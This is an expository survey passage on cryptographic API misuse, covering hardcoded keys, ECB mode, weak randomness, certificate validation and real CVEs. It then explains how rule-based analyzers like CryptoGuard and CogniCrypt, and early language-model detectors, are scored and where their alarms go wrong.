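# Language Models as Detectors of Cryptographic API Misuse in Real Software

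## What cryptographic API misuse is and how detectors are scored

Cryptographic API misuse means calling a cryptographic library in a way that loses the protection it could give. Most programmers use a library written by specialists rather than write encryption code themselves. They call it through its application programming interface (API), the set of functions that other programs may call. A typical encryption call takes a key, a message and a few settings, and returns ciphertext. The library will run its algorithm correctly on almost any arguments, including ones that make the result insecure. For example, a message encrypted under a key of sixteen zero bytes looks as scrambled as one encrypted under a good key, but anyone who tries that key can read it.

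Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, define misuse as using cryptographic functions incorrectly through an API, in a way that introduces vulnerabilities and compromises the functions' theoretical guarantees. This gives developers a false sense of security, since they rely on guarantees that no longer hold for their program. Misuse is also hard to notice because data still decrypts, logins still succeed and the tests pass. Older research summarized in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) identifies misuse as the leading source of cryptographic vulnerabilities in real software.

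Automatic detectors can help programmers find cryptographic API misuse. A rule-based analyzer, such as CryptoGuard for Java, checks code against fixed, human-written rules without running it. A language model can assess the same code using its context, and researchers have been comparing the two approaches since at least 2024. Most of the mistakes these detectors look for fall into a few categories.

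### Hardcoded keys

In this Python example a programmer has typed the key into the source code:

```python
key = b"0123456789abcdef"
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
```

AES (Advanced Encryption Standard) is the most widely used symmetric cipher, a type that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Its strength doesn't matter here because anyone who can read the source code or take apart a shipped copy of the program has the key. A safe program generates the key once from the operating system's secure random source, for example with `secrets.token_bytes(32)`, and keeps it outside the code in a store with restricted access.

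Real hardcoded keys are often less obvious. *From base cases to backdoors* (2025), a study of unusual misuses, reproduces Java lines in which the key is a long, random-looking string, in one case written in Base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse. Such a key would be hard to guess, but anyone who has the code can read it. Cho, Yu and Woo, in *CRYPTBARA*, give a Python example in which a function derives the key from what the user types and uses a fixed string if the user types nothing, so the program is unsafe only for users who leave the input blank.

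A hardcoded key in Kiali, a management console for the Istio networking layer, is listed as CVE-2020-1764 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Kiali gave each user who logged in a JSON Web Token, a piece of signed text that the browser presents with later requests. The default configuration file contained the signing key, so every installation that kept the default shared it. An attacker could use the publicly known default key to sign a token for any user and gain access as that user. The detection script in Kiali's *Security Bulletins* checks whether an installation's signing key is something other than "kiali", which suggests that the default was the product's name.

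According to Red Hat's *CVE-2020-1764*, an intruder could perform every administrative function through Kiali's API, including reading logs and rerouting all traffic to one machine. Red Hat scored the flaw 8.6 out of 10. Red Hat's own OpenShift Service Mesh used the same default key but was harder to attack, because its login also involved a separate access token that an attacker would have had to capture first. Kiali fixed the problem in version 1.15.1.

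Some programs avoid storing a key by deriving one from a password. People choose guessable passwords, so a derivation function such as PBKDF2 repeats a hash computation many times to make each guess expensive. It also mixes in a salt, a random value that prevents an attacker from preparing one table of guesses for all users. A low iteration count removes most of that cost:

```python
key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, salt, 1000)
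```

Cho and colleagues set the minimum at 100,000 iterations, which would make every guess take a hundred times as much computation as it does with this line. The JavaScript library crypto-js used a single iteration by default (CVE-2023-46233). In practice, the iteration count is often set in a different function or file from the call that uses it. A misuse spread across several functions is called inter-procedural, and the flaw isn't visible in any single function.

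### ECB mode and static initialization vectors

AES encrypts blocks of 16 bytes. For anything longer, the programmer has to choose a mode of operation, a scheme for applying the cipher to a sequence of blocks. Electronic codebook mode (ECB) is the simplest:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
```

It encrypts every block separately under the same key. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the plaintext blocks and E is encryption under the key K, each ciphertext block is

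Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ)

In ECB mode, two ciphertext blocks encrypted under the same key are equal exactly when their plaintext blocks are equal. Suppose a clinic encrypts a column of test results this way, and each result, "positive" or "negative", fills one padded block. The encrypted column then contains exactly two distinct values. An attacker who knows one patient's result can work out everyone else's without learning anything about the key. The attacker can also copy one patient's block over another's, and the program will decrypt it without raising an error.

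The usual safe form is an authenticated mode such as GCM, which hides repetitions and also detects changes to the ciphertext:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
ciphertext, tag = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(data)
```

The program must keep the tag and check it when decrypting. It must also keep the nonce, a single-use value that the Python library generates automatically in this case.

A search for the letters "ECB" would miss many cases. In Java's standard implementation, `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` defaults to ECB because it names no mode. *From base cases to backdoors* also contains code that conceals the choice, including a class that uses GCM with a hardcoded key to hide its use of ECB elsewhere, and another that turns the text "CBC" into "ECB" with XOR. Lists of detection rules typically include ECB, as in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), a study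 of servers that connect language models to outside tools.

Cipher block chaining (CBC), an older alternative, combines each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

The first block has no predecessor, so the program supplies an initialization vector (IV) instead. The IV need not be secret, but it must be fresh and unpredictable for each message. With a static IV, identical messages encrypted under the same key produce identical ciphertexts, and messages that start with the same blocks produce ciphertexts that start the same way. This exposes repetition between messages, much as ECB exposes repeated blocks. The networking tool NetBird had a hardcoded IV (CVE-2024-41260), which, as Andersson and Monperrus describe, let attackers spot repeated plaintexts or build a dictionary of ciphertexts. Repeating a nonce under the same key in GCM is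 worse, because it can also let an attacker forge messages.

### Weak randomness

Keys, nonces and login tokens protect something only as long as an attacker cannot predict them. Ordinary random number generators, the kind that games and simulations use, are deterministic: whoever knows the starting value, or seed, can reproduce the whole sequence. A common mistake in the language Go is to take the seed from the clock:

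```go
r := rand.New(rand.NewSource(time.Now().Unix())) // math/rand
token := r.Int63()
```

The clock here counts whole seconds, and a day has 86,400 of them. An attacker who knows on which day the program drew the token therefore has at most 86,400 candidates to try, even though the token looks like a 63-bit number. A laptop can try them all in a moment. Go's `crypto/rand` package is safe because it uses the operating system's secure source of randomness.

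For users who could not update, Kiali published a command that replaces its default key with 20 characters picked by the shell's `RANDOM` variable, which is not a cryptographically secure generator. Twenty characters from an alphabet of 62 allow about 2¹¹⁹ keys, but the command cannot produce more different keys than the generator has starting states. Istio's equivalent command avoids this problem by reading from `/dev/urandom`, the system's secure random source.

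The best documented of the named CVEs, and the most disputed, is in caddy-security, a plugin that handles logins for the Caddy web server. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the plugin in 2023 because the firm was considering it for internal services. Trail of Bits' *Security flaws in an SSO plugin for Caddy* (2023) describes ten vulnerabilities. In one, the plugin used `math/rand`, with a seed based on the Unix time, to generate multifactor authentication secrets, API keys, and the nonces in OAuth, the protocol behind buttons such as "sign in with Google". An attacker who predicted a nonce might replay an earlier login. The firm rated the flaw high in severity and recommended `crypto/rand`. The maintainers replied that they had no near-term plans to act on the report.

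The flaw later received the number CVE-2024-21495, and its public records now contradict each other. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-21495* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions before 1.0.42 as vulnerable. The Go Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Report* (2024), marked as unreviewed, lists all versions, with no known fix. Snyk, a security company, first added the flaw to its database but has since revoked the entry, *Insecure Randomness* (2024), and now deems the flaw "not a vulnerability". Nobody disputes that the plugin used the wrong generator, only whether that choice exposed anyone.

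### Missing certificate validation

TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts a connection and also lets the client check who is at the other end. The server presents a certificate, and the client verifies that an authority it trusts has signed it and that it belongs to the right server name. Programmers often switch the check off to get past an error during testing:

```go
config := tls.Config{InsecureSkipVerify: true}
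```

The connection is still encrypted, but the client will now set it up with any server. An attacker on the network path can present a homemade certificate, read and alter the traffic, and pass it on to the real server. It is safer to leave the check on, which is the default. If an organization runs its own certificate authority, the program can add it to the trusted list with `tls.Config{RootCAs: trustedRoots}`. A similar flaw occurs in SSH, the protocol for remote logins, when a client accepts any server's host key.

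In Traefik, a widely used program that receives web traffic and distributes it to the servers behind it, the check went missing through a mix-up between two conventions. Administrators who move to Traefik from the web server NGINX can keep their old settings, among them `proxy-ssl-verify`, where "on" means that the proxy should verify certificates. Go's field has the opposite sense: "true" means skip. The security company AISLE found that the translation between them was the wrong way round:

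```go
InsecureSkipVerify: strings.ToLower(ptr.Deref(cfg.ProxySSLVerify, "off")) == "on"
```

An administrator who wrote "on" made this comparison true and so disabled verification. Replacing the last "on" with "off" fixed it. NIST's *CVE-2025-66491 Detail* lists versions 3.5.0 to 3.6.2 as having the inverted logic. AISLE's *CVE-2025-66491* adds that the flaw survived for about five months, partly because one of the project's own tests expected the wrong result. The flaw affected only an experimental component and only administrators who had set the option, since leaving it unset happened to keep verification on. An attacker also needed to be positioned between Traefik and the servers behind it. The severity score was a moderate 5.9.

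AISLE found the flaw with its own autonomous analyzer. The company argues that conventional scanners would miss it because the line is an ordinary comparison and is wrong only because of what the two settings mean. AISLE sells the analyzer, so it has an interest in that argument, but the example shows why a detector may need to analyze what code means as well as its syntax.

### Three places where cryptography can fail

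All these named flaws except the one in crypto-js are in the calling program, where misuse detectors usually look for them. In those cases, AES, TLS and the libraries that implement them worked as documented, and each fix changed Kiali, NetBird or Traefik.

A flaw can also lie inside the library, when the code that implements a sound algorithm has an error, such as a skipped check or a miscalculation for rare inputs. A program that calls the library correctly is still exposed, and its developers can do little until the library's maintainers publish a fix. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that incorrect implementation caused the vulnerabilities that the company's language model Claude Mythos Preview had earlier found in several major cryptographic libraries.

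The same publication reports mathematical weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. These affect every implementation, however careful, and fixing them requires larger keys or a different algorithm. Anthropic's main example is HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that effectively halves its key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no production system uses HAWK. Researchers completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for post-quantum encryption, with an hour's computation on a laptop.

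A weakness in the mathematics can be anything from a theoretical speed-up to a total break. Claude's improved attack on AES, for instance, works on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and assumes that the attacker can obtain encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. Weaknesses in cryptography already in use are more serious. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that researchers at both companies had found such weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

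Some cases fall between misuse by the calling program and a flaw in the algorithm or library. MD5, an old hash function, is mathematically broken, but a program that relies on it for security is misusing its library, because the library offers better functions. The web framework Beego did this when it built cache keys with MD5 (CVE-2024-55885). The single iteration in crypto-js was a bad library default, but a program could have avoided it by passing its own iteration count. Detectors normally report both as misuse, which is reasonable because the calling program can fix them.

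### Precision, recall and F1

To score a detector, researchers run it on code in which they already know the misuses. A misuse that a benchmark's authors have labelled as present is a ground-truth misuse. An alarm that matches one is a true positive (TP). An alarm about a flaw that is not there is a false positive (FP), and a misuse without an alarm is a false negative (FN). Three measures follow from these counts:

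- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of existing misuses that the detector finds: TP / (TP + FN).
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If 2% of the calls in a program are misuses, a useless detector that flags every call has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. The ordinary average of the two would be 51%, but the F1 score is about 4%.

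None of these measures counts the safe calls that a detector rightly leaves alone, and so precision and F1 depend heavily on how many safe calls the test contains. Take an invented codebase with 1,000 cryptographic calls, of which 20 are misuses. A detector finds 90% of the misuses and wrongly flags 5% of the safe calls. It raises 18 correct alarms, and 49 false ones from the 980 safe calls. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are right, a precision of 27%. Run the same detector, with the same two error rates, on a benchmark made up half of misuses and half of safe code, and it looks excellent:

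| | Benchmark (100 misuses, 100 safe calls) | Codebase (20 misuses, 980 safe calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 5 | 49 |
| Missed misuses | 10 | 2 |
| Precision | 95% | 27% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 score | 92% | 41% |

In general, if b is the share of calls that are misuses, r the recall and f the share of safe calls that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

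When b is small, the second term makes up most of the denominator unless f is tiny. To reach 90% precision in the invented codebase, the detector could raise only 2 false alarms among 980 safe calls, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% instead of 5%. A developer who has to open 67 reports to find 18 real problems may well stop opening them. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that error rates measured on short benchmark programs carry over to real code, which is longer and more tangled.

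Recall is hard to measure outside a benchmark because nobody has a complete list of the misuses in a large project. Andersson and Monperrus, who ran four analyzers on 328 Go projects, had no ground truth and examined samples of the alarms by hand. They also found ineffectual true positives, which are alarms that match a rule correctly but do not matter for security. For example, one analyzer flagged a weak key in a function that only computed fingerprints of files. If 6 of the 18 correct alarms in the invented codebase were of this kind, only 12 of the 67 alarms (18%) would point to a real danger.

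Whether an alarm counts as correct depends on who labels the data, and reasonable people can disagree. Anyone labeling the Caddy plugin for a benchmark would have to choose between the judgments of Trail of Bits, which rated the plugin's random number generation a high-severity flaw, and Snyk, which withdrew the advisory. That choice would determine whether an alarm on the plugin raised or lowered a detector's precision.

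## How rule-based analyzers work and how reliable their alarms are

CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt are academic rule-based analyzers for Java. CryptoGuard searches for forbidden patterns, while CogniCrypt compares the code with descriptions of correct use. Their developers reported precision between 85% and 99%. Other researchers later ran the tools on different programs and found many more false alarms. Some came from bugs in the tools, and others from rules that ignore the code's purpose.

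### How CryptoGuard traces a key to its source

*CryptoGuard* (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) defines 16 rules for Java programs. It groups the rules by the attack that breaking them makes possible and rates their severity.

| Attack | What triggers an alarm (rule number) | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a secret | Constant or predictable keys (1), passwords for password-based encryption (2), keystore passwords (3) | High |
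| Intercepting a connection | Hostname checks that accept any host (4), certificate checks that accept any certificate (5), TLS sockets without a hostname check (6), plain HTTP addresses (7) | High |
| Predicting random values | Constant seeds (8), the generator `java.util.Random` (9) | Medium |
| Chosen-plaintext attack | Fixed salts (10), ECB mode (11), fixed IVs in CBC mode (12) | Medium |
| Brute force | Fewer than 1,000 iterations in password-based encryption (13), ciphers with 64-bit blocks such as DES (14), short RSA or elliptic-curve keys (15), weak hashes such as MD5 (16) | Low, but high for rule 16 |

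A keystore is a password-protected file in which Java programs keep keys and certificates. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can obtain encryptions of messages they choose.

Some of the rules need little analysis. For rule 9, CryptoGuard only looks for uses of `java.util.Random`. Rules about constants are harder to check because the constant may be far from the cryptographic call. In this example, adapted from one in the paper, the function that encrypts gets its key from elsewhere:

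```java
byte[] encrypt(byte[] data, String secret) throws Exception {
    byte[] raw = secret.getBytes("UTF-8");
    SecretKeySpec key = new SecretKeySpec(raw, "AES");
    // ... encrypts data with key and returns the result
}

void backUp(byte[] data) throws Exception {
    encrypt(data, loadSecret("backup.key"));
}

static String loadSecret(String name) {
    String value = Settings.get(name);
    if (value == null) value = "defaultkey";
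    return value;
}
```

CryptoGuard uses program slicing, which extracts only the statements that can affect a chosen value. A backward slice starts at a sensitive parameter and works back to the places its value can come from:

1. CryptoGuard finds each call that creates a `SecretKeySpec` and starts from the key argument, here `raw`.
2. The program computes `raw` from `secret`, so the analysis continues with `secret`.
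3. `secret` is a parameter, so its value comes from whatever function calls `encrypt`. The analysis moves up to each caller, here `backUp`.
4. `backUp` gets the value from `loadSecret`. The analysis moves sideways into that function and finds two possible origins: the program's settings and the constant "defaultkey".

The analysis is fast because it covers only the slice. Apache Hadoop has about 2.5 million lines of code, but CryptoGuard took an average of only 3.3 minutes per project across 46 Apache projects.

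The slice in the example contains the constants "UTF-8", "backup.key" and "defaultkey", but only the last is a hardcoded key. "UTF-8" names a text encoding, and "backup.key" is the name under which the program looks up the real key. A simple search for constants would report all three, so CryptoGuard discards constants that describe the state of a variable, serve as lookup names, give the size of an array or a position in it, have a type that a key cannot have, or are overwritten before use. These filters removed 76% of the alerts in the Apache projects and 80% in 6,181 Android apps.

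The filters are based on assumptions about how programmers usually write code, so they can discard a real finding. For example, the call `DatatypeConverter.parseHexBinary("6A5B7C8A")` turns a constant into key bytes. If the analysis stops before it enters `parseHexBinary`, a filter will treat the constant as a lookup name and drop it. CryptoGuard often stops early because it follows sideways calls only one level deep to save time. For this reason, it missed 11 misuses in its developers' own benchmark, CryptoAPI-Bench, that a deeper search would find.

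CryptoGuard also ignores which path the program will take at a branch. Apache Jackrabbit Oak, for instance, first sets an iteration count to 0 and then replaces any count below 1 with a proper default. The zero never reaches the encryption call, but CryptoGuard still reports it. Oracle's Parfait analyzer has the same limitation. *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020) reports that Parfait's precision on CryptoAPI-Bench is 86.62%, or 100% when path-dependent test cases are excluded.

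Rahaman and colleagues checked all 1,295 CryptoGuard alarms in the Apache projects by hand and judged 1,277 correct, a precision of 98.61%. Of the 18 false alarms, 17 came from the shallow search and one from the missing path analysis. However, they counted an alarm as correct if the code matched the rule, so Hadoop's use of MD5 to detect accidental damage to stored files counted as a misuse even though no attacker is involved.

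### How CogniCrypt checks the order of calls

An analyzer that looks for a list of forbidden patterns misses any mistake that is not on the list. *CrySL* (Krüger, Späth et al., 2017) therefore introduced a language in which cryptography experts describe the correct use of each Java class. CogniCrypt turns these descriptions into an analysis that reports every departure from them.

The rule for `KeyGenerator`, the Java class that creates keys, includes this line:

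`GetInstance, Init?, GenKey`

The question mark makes a step optional. Other rules use a star for a step that may occur any number of times, including none, and a plus sign for one that must occur at least once, as *Dealing with Variability in API Misuse Specification* (2021) explains. CogniCrypt converts the line into a state machine, a set of stages with permitted moves between them:

| Current state | Permitted call | Next state |
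|---|---|---|
| Start | `getInstance` | Created |
| Created | `init` | Configured |
| Created | `generateKey` | Finished |
| Configured | `generateKey` | Finished |

CogniCrypt follows each `KeyGenerator` object through the program and raises an alarm if the current state doesn't allow a call or if the object never reaches "Finished". The rule also restricts values. For example, an AES key must have 128, 192 or 256 bits.

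Rules for different classes depend on each other. When a `KeyGenerator` satisfies its rule, CogniCrypt marks the key it produces as `generatedKey`, and the rule for `Cipher`, the class that encrypts, requires that mark. A hard-coded key lacks the mark, so CogniCrypt can report it without searching for constants. However, one missing mark can set off several alarms, because every object that depends on the unmarked one also fails its rule.

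This approach catches errors that CryptoGuard's 16 rules do not cover, such as a program that prepares a digital signature but never calls `sign`. But CogniCrypt also flags safe code that the experts did not foresee. Like CryptoGuard, it does not track which path the program takes. If a program feeds data to a hash function inside a loop, CogniCrypt treats zero iterations as possible and warns that the hash may receive no data.

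Two of the developers read the code of 50 Android apps to check the alarms. They confirmed 25 of 27 alarms about call order (92.6%) and 110 of 129 about forbidden values (85.3%). They counted an alarm as correct if the code broke the rule, even if the rule itself might be wrong. They did not check the alarms about missing marks.

### False alarms in Android apps and firmware

In *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the alarms of three detectors more critically. They ran CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt on 3,489 open-source Android apps. They also ran CryptoREX, a simpler tool with six rules for compiled programs, on 1,177 firmware images from six vendors, including Netgear and D-Link.

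They separated false positives, which come from bugs and other limitations in the analyzer, from ineffectual true positives, which come from rules that are too broad or ignore context. Better program analysis can remove false positives but not ineffectual true positives.

The clearest false positive involves the text "jks", the name of Java's standard keystore type. An app opens a keystore with a password from a variable, which is safe as far as this code shows. Before CryptoGuard analyzes the app, another program, Soot, translates the code into simpler steps. In shortened form, they look like this:

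```
r2 = KeyStore.getDefaultType()     // "jks"
r3 = KeyStore.getInstance(r2)
r2 = this.pwd                      // r2 now holds the password
r5 = r2.toCharArray()
r3.load(r4, r5)                    // opens the keystore
```

The translation uses `r2` twice, first for the keystore type and then for the password. CryptoGuard starts from `r5` and traces back to `r2`, then to `this.pwd`. It should stop following `r2` there, since that line overwrote the earlier value. Instead it continues to the first line, finds "jks" and reports it as a constant password.

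Chen and colleagues corrected this bug and ran CryptoGuard again on all the apps, which showed how many alarms it had caused:

| Alarm (rule number) | Raised | False because of this bug |
|---|---|---|
| Constant keys and passwords (1, 2) | 972 | 599 (62%) |
| Constant keystore passwords (3) | 364 | 118 (32%) |
| Constant seeds (8) | 105 | 13 (12%) |
| Fixed salts (10) | 150 | 20 (13%) |
| Fixed IVs (12) | 490 | 82 (17%) |
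| Too few iterations (13) | 1,510 | 1,438 (95%) |

Of these 3,591 alarms, 2,270 (63%) were false because of a single bug. CryptoGuard's developers missed it partly because they checked their alarms in Apache projects by hand but none in Android apps. The bug affected many more alarms about iteration counts after a newer version of Soot named variables differently, which let CryptoGuard follow more of them.

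CogniCrypt had bugs too, including one that made it report randomly generated passwords as hardcoded. Many more of its false alarms came from rules that described correct use too narrowly. One rule requires every IV to come fresh from a secure random generator. This is right for encryption, but decryption must reuse the IV from the original encryption. Chen and colleagues counted at least 280 false alarms of this kind. Another rule left out common Android keystore types, which made 331 of 344 alarms about keystore settings ineffectual.

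Alarms about ECB mode show why context matters. ECB is unsafe for whole messages, but for a single block it returns E_K(P), which is just the basic AES operation, and every other AES mode is built on that operation. Counter mode, for example, encrypts a series of counter values and combines the results with the message:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E_K(counter + i)

The counter values never repeat under the same key, so equal plaintext blocks no longer give equal ciphertext blocks. Java's standard library has no separate function for the basic AES operation, so a programmer building a secure mode has to request `AES/ECB/NoPadding`, the same string a careless programmer would use.

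CryptoGuard raised 57 alarms about this setting, and Chen and colleagues judged 22 of them ineffectual. Three came from Google's Tink library, which uses the setting to build a secure mode called EAX, and two from an app that uses it to build another secure mode, OCB. The other 17 came from Bitcoin wallets that follow BIP38, a standard for encrypting private keys. To recognize these cases, a detector must work out what the surrounding code does with the encrypted blocks. Crylogger, which records cryptographic calls while an app runs, avoids the EAX alarms by counting the blocks the app encrypts.

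Other rules also ignore context. The rule for `java.util.Random` raised 9,042 alarms, more than any other CryptoGuard rule. At least 2,602 of them flagged harmless uses, such as animating the screen or choosing the next track in a media player. Of the 1,645 alarms about unencrypted HTTP addresses, 477 concerned connections that never leave the device.

Some labels are more debatable. Chen and colleagues also count an alarm as ineffectual if a published standard requires the weak method. NTLM, an old Microsoft login protocol, requires MD5 and DES in ECB mode, and a library that supports it caused 233 of CryptoGuard's 716 alarms about ECB and weak ciphers. The library's developers cannot change NTLM on their own, but users who rely on it may still be at risk. Chen and colleagues also treat 22 CogniCrypt alarms about iteration counts as false because CogniCrypt requires 10,000 iterations, while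 the accepted minimum at the time was 1,000. These alarms would be correct under the minimum of 100,000 that Cho and colleagues use.

The study also found bugs that hide real misuses. CryptoGuard's rule 5 should catch apps that accept any server's certificate, but its check of server certificates never ran because one entry in an internal table overwrote another. Another bug made CryptoGuard ignore RSA keys with an odd number of bits, so a weak 1,023-bit key would pass.

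Apart from the corrected bugs, these figures do not give an overall false-alarm rate, because Chen and colleagues chose alarms that were frequent or looked suspicious. They also acknowledge that other researchers might label some of the alarms differently.

### A random sample from 936 Java applications

Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, drew a random sample of alarms instead. They ran CogniCrypt on 936 open-source Java applications, most of them from projects that company employees develop or guide. Only 210 of the applications used a cryptographic library that the study covered, and CogniCrypt reported at least one misuse in 185 of those. The study is often cited for finding that 88.1% of applications misuse cryptography, but that figure is the share of these 210 applications with at least one alarm, before anyone had checked the alarms.

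The researchers then read 157 of the 2,695 reported misuses, with at least two reviewers for each. They found 31 reports too confusing to judge, and considered about 74% of the other 126 correct. Mistakes in the rules caused 17 of the false alarms. One rule contained the misspelling "OEAP" for OAEP, a secure padding scheme for RSA, so CogniCrypt flagged programs that used the correct name. The precision would have been 84% if the researchers had assumed the rules were right, as CogniCrypt's developers did in their own evaluation.

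Even a correct alarm may not indicate a security problem. `MessageDigest`, Java's class for hash functions, accounted for 472 of the reported misuses. In the sample, 22.86% of the alarms about it concerned code with no security purpose, a share the authors round to one in four. The machine-learning library Deeplearning4j, for example, uses MD5 to check that a calculation has not changed its input. The percentage is consistent with 8 harmless cases out of 35, a sample so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 39%.

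The sample also contained 13 deliberate misuses from the test files of another code analyzer, whose developers had written insecure code to check that their tool would find it.

### Four analyzers on 328 Go projects

The two Java tools could be unusual, so a study of newer analyzers for another language is a useful comparison. Andersson and Monperrus ran four on 328 Go projects: GitHub's CodeQL, the academic tool Gopher, the community project Gosec and the commercial product Snyk Code. Snyk says that Snyk Code also uses an "AI engine", whose details are secret, so it is not purely rule-based.

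The tools reported 7,473 misuses on 6,152 different lines of code. All four flagged the same line in only 1.3% of cases, and for 92.6% of the lines that Gosec reported, no other tool raised an alarm.

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of misuse. For insecure random numbers, Gosec raised 2,517 alarms, Snyk Code 17, CodeQL 14 and Gopher none. Gosec reports calls to functions on a fixed list, whereas CodeQL raises an alarm only if a value from Go's ordinary generator, `math/rand`, reaches a cryptographic function. A dice roll in a game could therefore trigger Gosec but not CodeQL, and both tools would be working as designed.

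The tools also differ in coverage. Only three of the study's 14 categories fall within the scope of all four, and Gopher failed to run on 22.9% of the projects, so full agreement was impossible for many lines. All four cover TLS problems, which allows a fairer comparison, but even there the tools agreed on only 80 of 1,391 lines (6%).

Andersson and Monperrus read small samples of the alarms:

| Alarms | Tools that raised them | Result of the manual check |
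|---|---|---|
| TLS problems | Gosec only | 3 of 5 false |
| TLS problems | Snyk Code only | None of 5 false |
| TLS problems | All four | None of 5 false |
| Missing SSH host check | CodeQL, Gopher and Gosec | None of 5 false |
| Short keys | CodeQL, Gosec and Snyk Code | 4 of 5 irrelevant to security |

The paper concludes that alarms raised by several tools at once are more likely to be correct, and suggests combining the tools. The samples support this only weakly. A detector with a precision of 55% would produce five correct alarms in a row about one time in twenty. Tools may also agree because a pattern is easy to find. All five shared TLS alarms concerned `InsecureSkipVerify`, the Go setting that turns off certificate checks. For short keys, three tools agreed on five lines, but four of these were in mock or example code that is unlikely to reach users.

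The study has no ground truth, so it cannot measure any tool's recall. It also checked too few alarms from each tool to rank the tools by precision. The tools raised 7,473 alarms in total, but the number of real misuses could be much lower, or higher if the tools missed many.

The benchmark labels used to measure an analyzer's precision can be wrong. In *FP-Predictor*, Ohlmer, Schlichtig and Bodden (2026) trained a small neural network to filter out CogniCrypt's false alarms and tested it on CryptoAPI-Bench. CogniCrypt raised 91 alarms on code that the benchmark labels vulnerable and 27 on code that it labels secure, a precision of 77%. The network classified 26 of the 27 as real problems, which are errors according to the labels. When the researchers read the code, they found insecure or questionable patterns in 22 of the 26, including an unprotected key in one file. If all 22 count as misuses,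 CogniCrypt's precision on the same alarms rises to 96%. The researchers had an interest in this result because it also made their filter look better, but they note that it agrees with another group's corrections to the benchmark.

### What fixed rules do well

Rule-based analyzers normally give the same result each time they run on the same code, as long as the tool and its rules don't change. A developer can therefore run one after every change and look only at the new alarms. False alarms can also be traced to their cause and corrected for everyone. Chen and colleagues removed 2,270 false alarms by fixing one bug, and Wickert and colleagues corrected the misspelled OAEP rule for all later users of CogniCrypt.

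The tools are quick to run. CogniCrypt took 108 seconds on average for an Android app. In the Go study, the median time for a project ranged from 16 seconds for Snyk Code to 219 seconds for CodeQL. Wickert and colleagues estimate that even a plain text search could have found 25 of the 93 correct alarms in their sample.

Rule-based analyzers can also search far more code than a human reviewer could. CryptoGuard reported about 130,000 violations in 6,181 Android apps, and 95% of them were in libraries that the apps' developers had included but probably never read. However, the analysis of 9% of the apps exceeded a 10-minute limit and gave only partial results.

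A rule-based analyzer can find only what its rules describe. Tests with deliberately altered code had already shown that some tools recognize the weak cipher "DES" but may miss "des". *From base cases to backdoors* looked for unusual code in 140,431 cryptographic calls from 20,508 Android apps. It identified 23 basic ways of writing such calls and tested popular detectors on them. Twelve of the 23 were beyond every detector tested, and those 12 account for about 12,800 calls in the apps. Some apps select the weak cipher RC2 by its official number, 1.2.840.113549.3.2, so a search for its name finds nothing. In ten other cases, the Java code fetched the cipher's name from a separate compiled library, and all ten were misuses.

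## Language models tested on small benchmark programs

In 2024, three research groups tested language models on short Java programs with known misuses. The models found most of the misuses, often more than CryptoGuard did, but they usually flagged most of the safe programs too. The best-known benchmark has so few safe programs that these false alarms barely lower a detector's score. The models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the defects in the benchmarks would also distort tests of newer models.

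### The test sets

Rahaman and colleagues built CryptoAPI-Bench to compare CryptoGuard with other analyzers. Each program should contain either one misuse or none. In the basic cases, the flaw sits in a single function. The advanced cases spread it over several functions or classes, or make it depend on which branch the program takes. These lines come from one of the branch cases, in shortened form:

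```java
int choice = 2;
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("RC2");     // weak cipher
if (choice > 1) {
    cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");
}
```

The program replaces RC2 with AES before it encrypts anything, so the benchmark labels it safe. CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt, which do not track paths, both flag it.

CryptoAPI-Bench covers CryptoGuard's 16 rules. *CRYLOGGER* (2020) points out that it has no cases for rules that CryptoGuard doesn't support. *CamBench* (2022), a plan for an independent benchmark, warns of bias in test sets that researchers create alongside their own detector. Any such bias in CryptoAPI-Bench should favor CryptoGuard over a language model.

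MASC is a program that generates test cases. Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, collected 105 kinds of misuse and wrote 12 operations that rewrite them, so that the code stays insecure but looks different. They produced 20,303 variants and found 19 previously unknown flaws in nine analyzers. Two typical variants look like this:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES".replace("A", "D"));                      // DES
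MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA-256".replace("SHA-256", "MD5"));   // MD5
```

Hardly anyone would write these lines by accident, but Ami and colleagues also considered developers who want to evade a security check, such as a contractor in a hurry. *From base cases to backdoors* found strange code in real Android apps, though not necessarily in these forms.

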